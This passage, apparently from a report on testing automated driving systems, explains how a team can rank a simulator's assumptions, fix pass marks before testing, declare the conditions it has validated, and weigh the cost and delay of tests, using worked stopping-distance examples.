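These recommendations and the methods in earlier sections suggest an order in which a team can work, although no standard prescribes this exact order. The team lists the model's assumptions, finds out which could change its decision, and chooses the most independent test it can carry out for each of those. It sets the pass mark before running each test. Afterwards it states the range of conditions in which it has checked the model, and once the system is in use, it watches for conditions outside that range.

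Lambertenghi and colleagues divide a driving test into six components: the road and weather, other road users, sensing, the estimate of the car's position, its physical movement, and the computer and software that control it. A team can build its list by asking what the simulator assumes about each one. This is a good stage to bring in outsiders, because reading a list takes little effort and an omission will affect everything that follows. For example, someone who steers real robots might have asked early on what happens when the simulated robot hits a wall.

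### Finding the assumptions that can change the decision

The table shows how much the calculated stopping distance changes if the delay or the grip is slightly wrong, starting from a delay of 1.0 second and a grip of 0.8.

| Speed | Delay wrong by 0.1 seconds | Grip wrong by 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 1.0 m | 0.4 m |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 2.0 m | 1.6 m |
| 25 m/s (90 km/h) | 2.5 m | 2.5 m |
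| 30 m/s (108 km/h) | 3.0 m | 3.6 m |

At 10 m/s, the error in the delay matters more than twice as much as the error in grip. At 30 m/s, the error in grip matters more, because braking accounts for more of the stopping distance. A team that approves cars for town streets should therefore check the delay first, and one that approves them for motorways should start with grip. Barbedienne and colleagues warn that this kind of analysis, which makes small changes around one chosen set of conditions, may not hold under others.

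The ranking also depends on how wrong each figure could plausibly be. If the team doesn't know whether the road will be wet, the grip could be 0.4 instead of 0.8, which adds 6.4 metres to the braking distance at 10 m/s. Grip is then more urgent to check, even in town.

A change in the output matters only if it changes the decision. At 10 m/s the car should stop in 16.4 metres. If it has to stop within 20 metres, neither of the small errors in the table changes the decision. If the limit is 17 metres, an extra 0.1 seconds of delay turns a pass into a failure, but a reduction of 0.05 in grip does not. If the limit is 17.6 metres, neither error alone causes a failure but both together do, so a team that changes one parameter at a time will miss such cases.

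More thorough methods need more simulator runs. For a simulator with 20 parameters, changing each one once takes 21 runs, including one with nothing changed. The Morris method repeats this from several random starting points, so ten starting points take 210 runs. Sobol indices, which divide the variation in the output among the parameters and their combinations, might take about 22,000 runs with 1,000 samples. If each run lasts ten minutes on one computer, the three methods take about three and a half hours, a day and a half, and five months. Barbedienne and colleagues describe the Morris method as a common first step for choosing which parameters to study with a slower method.

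All these methods run the model, so a faulty model can give a faulty ranking. The simulator with compensating errors had a delay of 0.5 seconds and a grip of 0.575. At 20 m/s, it would rank an error of 0.05 in the grip above one of 0.1 seconds in the delay (3.1 metres against 2.0), when the reverse is true. The mistake does little harm here, because a team that then measured the grip would find 0.8 instead of 0.575 and know something was wrong. As with the nuclear engineers' rankings, runs of the model can't reveal the importance of anything it leaves out. The team has to rank missing assumptions by judgement, and outsiders can challenge that ranking.

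### Choosing the test and fixing the pass mark

If an assumption could change the decision, measuring it directly under realistic conditions is usually the best choice. If the team can't do that, it can change a learned model's inputs or run matched comparisons of the whole system. Using a second simulator is the last resort.

The team could learn more about tired drivers at night from a less independent test on a real road than from timing alert volunteers in a laboratory, so independence isn't the only consideration.

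How much error the team can accept in an assumption depends on the decision it has to make. If the car must stop within 17 metres from 10 m/s, the simulator predicts 16.4 metres and the assumed grip is right, the driver's reaction time can be at most about 0.06 seconds longer than assumed. Suppose individual drivers' reaction times have a standard deviation of 0.3 seconds (an invented figure). Timing 25 drivers would give the average to within only about 0.12 seconds, with 95% confidence, so the team would need to time about 100 to get within 0.06 seconds. If it also wants to protect pedestrians from drivers who react more slowly than average, it has to set a separate limit for them and will need more data.

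A team that chooses the pass mark after seeing the results can choose one that the model meets. Under the EU regulation, manufacturers must set the required level of agreement while they analyse the simulator, before validation, but they can choose the level. AI companies have similar freedom. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI's draft safety framework included specific capability thresholds, which the company removed from the final version in August 2025. By then xAI had released Grok 4, whose results on cybersecurity tests exceeded the draft's thresholds. A dated record held by outsiders would at least make such changes visible.

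Lambertenghi and colleagues want researchers to report false alarms as well as false clearances. False alarms lead engineers to investigate faults that don't exist. A stricter pass mark usually means fewer false clearances but more false alarms, so the team needs to decide in advance how many false alarms it will accept.

### Declaring the range and watching for departures

The EU regulation requires the credibility assessment to define an envelope within which the manufacturer can use the simulator. An envelope should cover combinations of conditions as well as each condition separately. A team that has tested dry roads at up to 30 m/s and wet roads at up to 10 m/s has no evidence about wet roads at 30 m/s. The simulator should flag such a case automatically, since people under pressure may overlook a limit in a handbook, or explain it away as the engineers who used Crater did.

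The range can also go out of date. A new tyre, sensor or version of the driving software may invalidate only some of the evidence. Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest recording which evidence supports which claim, so that a team can repeat only the tests that a change affects. Nobody yet knows how reliably this works. Lambertenghi and colleagues propose trying it after deliberate changes and counting the errors it misses that a full set of tests would have caught.

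Manufacturers must keep monitoring the system after approval. The reporting rules on EUR-Lex require them to notify the authorities of safety-critical events without delay and to report other serious problems, such as driving outside the approved conditions, within a month. Each year they must also show that the system's safety on the road is consistent with the assessment made before its release.

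Serious accidents are rare, so a team will learn faster if it also monitors the assumptions. A fleet of cars could record the delay in every hard stop, but an average can hide a change. Suppose the average delay is still 1.0 second, as the simulator assumes, but it has fallen to 0.9 seconds by day and risen to 1.5 seconds at night, when one in six stops happens. At 20 m/s, the night-time stops are 10 metres longer than predicted. The team would notice this only if it looked at day and night separately.

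### When no independent test is possible

When a team can't test an assumption independently at an acceptable cost or risk, it may still be able to bound the assumption by using the worst plausible value, as a threat modeller does by assuming that an untested step will succeed. If nobody can measure a road's grip, the team could assume 0.4, which gives a stopping distance of 22.7 metres at 10 m/s. This works only if the team knows whether a higher or lower value is more dangerous and has evidence for the limit. A grip of 0.4 would be too high if the road could be icy, because grip on ice might be as low as 0.1, which gives a stopping distance of 61 metres.

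The team could then narrow the claim, for example by approving the car only for ice-free roads. A narrower claim usually brings its own assumption, here that the car can recognise ice and will refuse to drive on it. Narrowing the claim is worthwhile if the new assumption is easier to test. Engineers can check an ice detector on a frozen track, but they can't measure the grip of every road in winter.

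If the worst plausible value makes the system fail and the team can't find a narrower claim that is still useful, it should withhold the decision. Lambertenghi and colleagues say that a verdict may have to remain unresolved if a plausible difference between simulation and reality could reverse it. A team under pressure may treat "unresolved" as a pass. It can prevent this by agreeing beforehand to keep the system off the road until someone resolves the question.

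### Cost and delay

Nobody can afford to test every assumption. A rough estimate of what a test is worth is

V = f × s × L − (1 − f) × a × H − C

where f is the chance that the assumption is false in a way that matters, s is the chance that the test detects this, and L is the loss the team would then avoid. The chance that the test rejects a true assumption is a, H is the cost of the resulting delay, and C is the cost of the test itself.

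Suppose a test that times drivers costs €50,000, detects a false delay 90% of the time and wrongly rejects a true one 10% of the time. A false delay would cause €5 million of harm (L), and a false alarm would cost €300,000 (all figures are invented). If the chance that the assumed delay is wrong is 20%, the test's value (V) is about €826,000. If the chance is only 1%, V is about −€35,000, and the team should spend its money on something else. For a catastrophe, nobody can estimate L well enough to justify a precise figure, but the formula can still help rank tests that guard against the same harm.

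The order of the tests affects how long testing takes. Suppose one test takes a day and has a 20% chance of finding a fault, while another takes 30 days and has a 30% chance. If a fault found by either test would send the team back to redesign the simulator, running the short test first takes 25 days on average and running the long one first takes almost 31. Quick tests should therefore usually come first, even if they are slightly less likely to find a fault. A long trial may still need to start early, because recruiting people and preparing equipment can take months.

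Delay can also lead to deaths. If a new braking system would prevent accidents, people will be hurt in cars without it while the team runs its checks. This is a reason to choose tests that could change the decision, and to release the system first in conditions where the evidence is already good. The risk of delay doesn't justify assuming that an untested system will prevent accidents, because that assumption may come from the simulator the team is checking.
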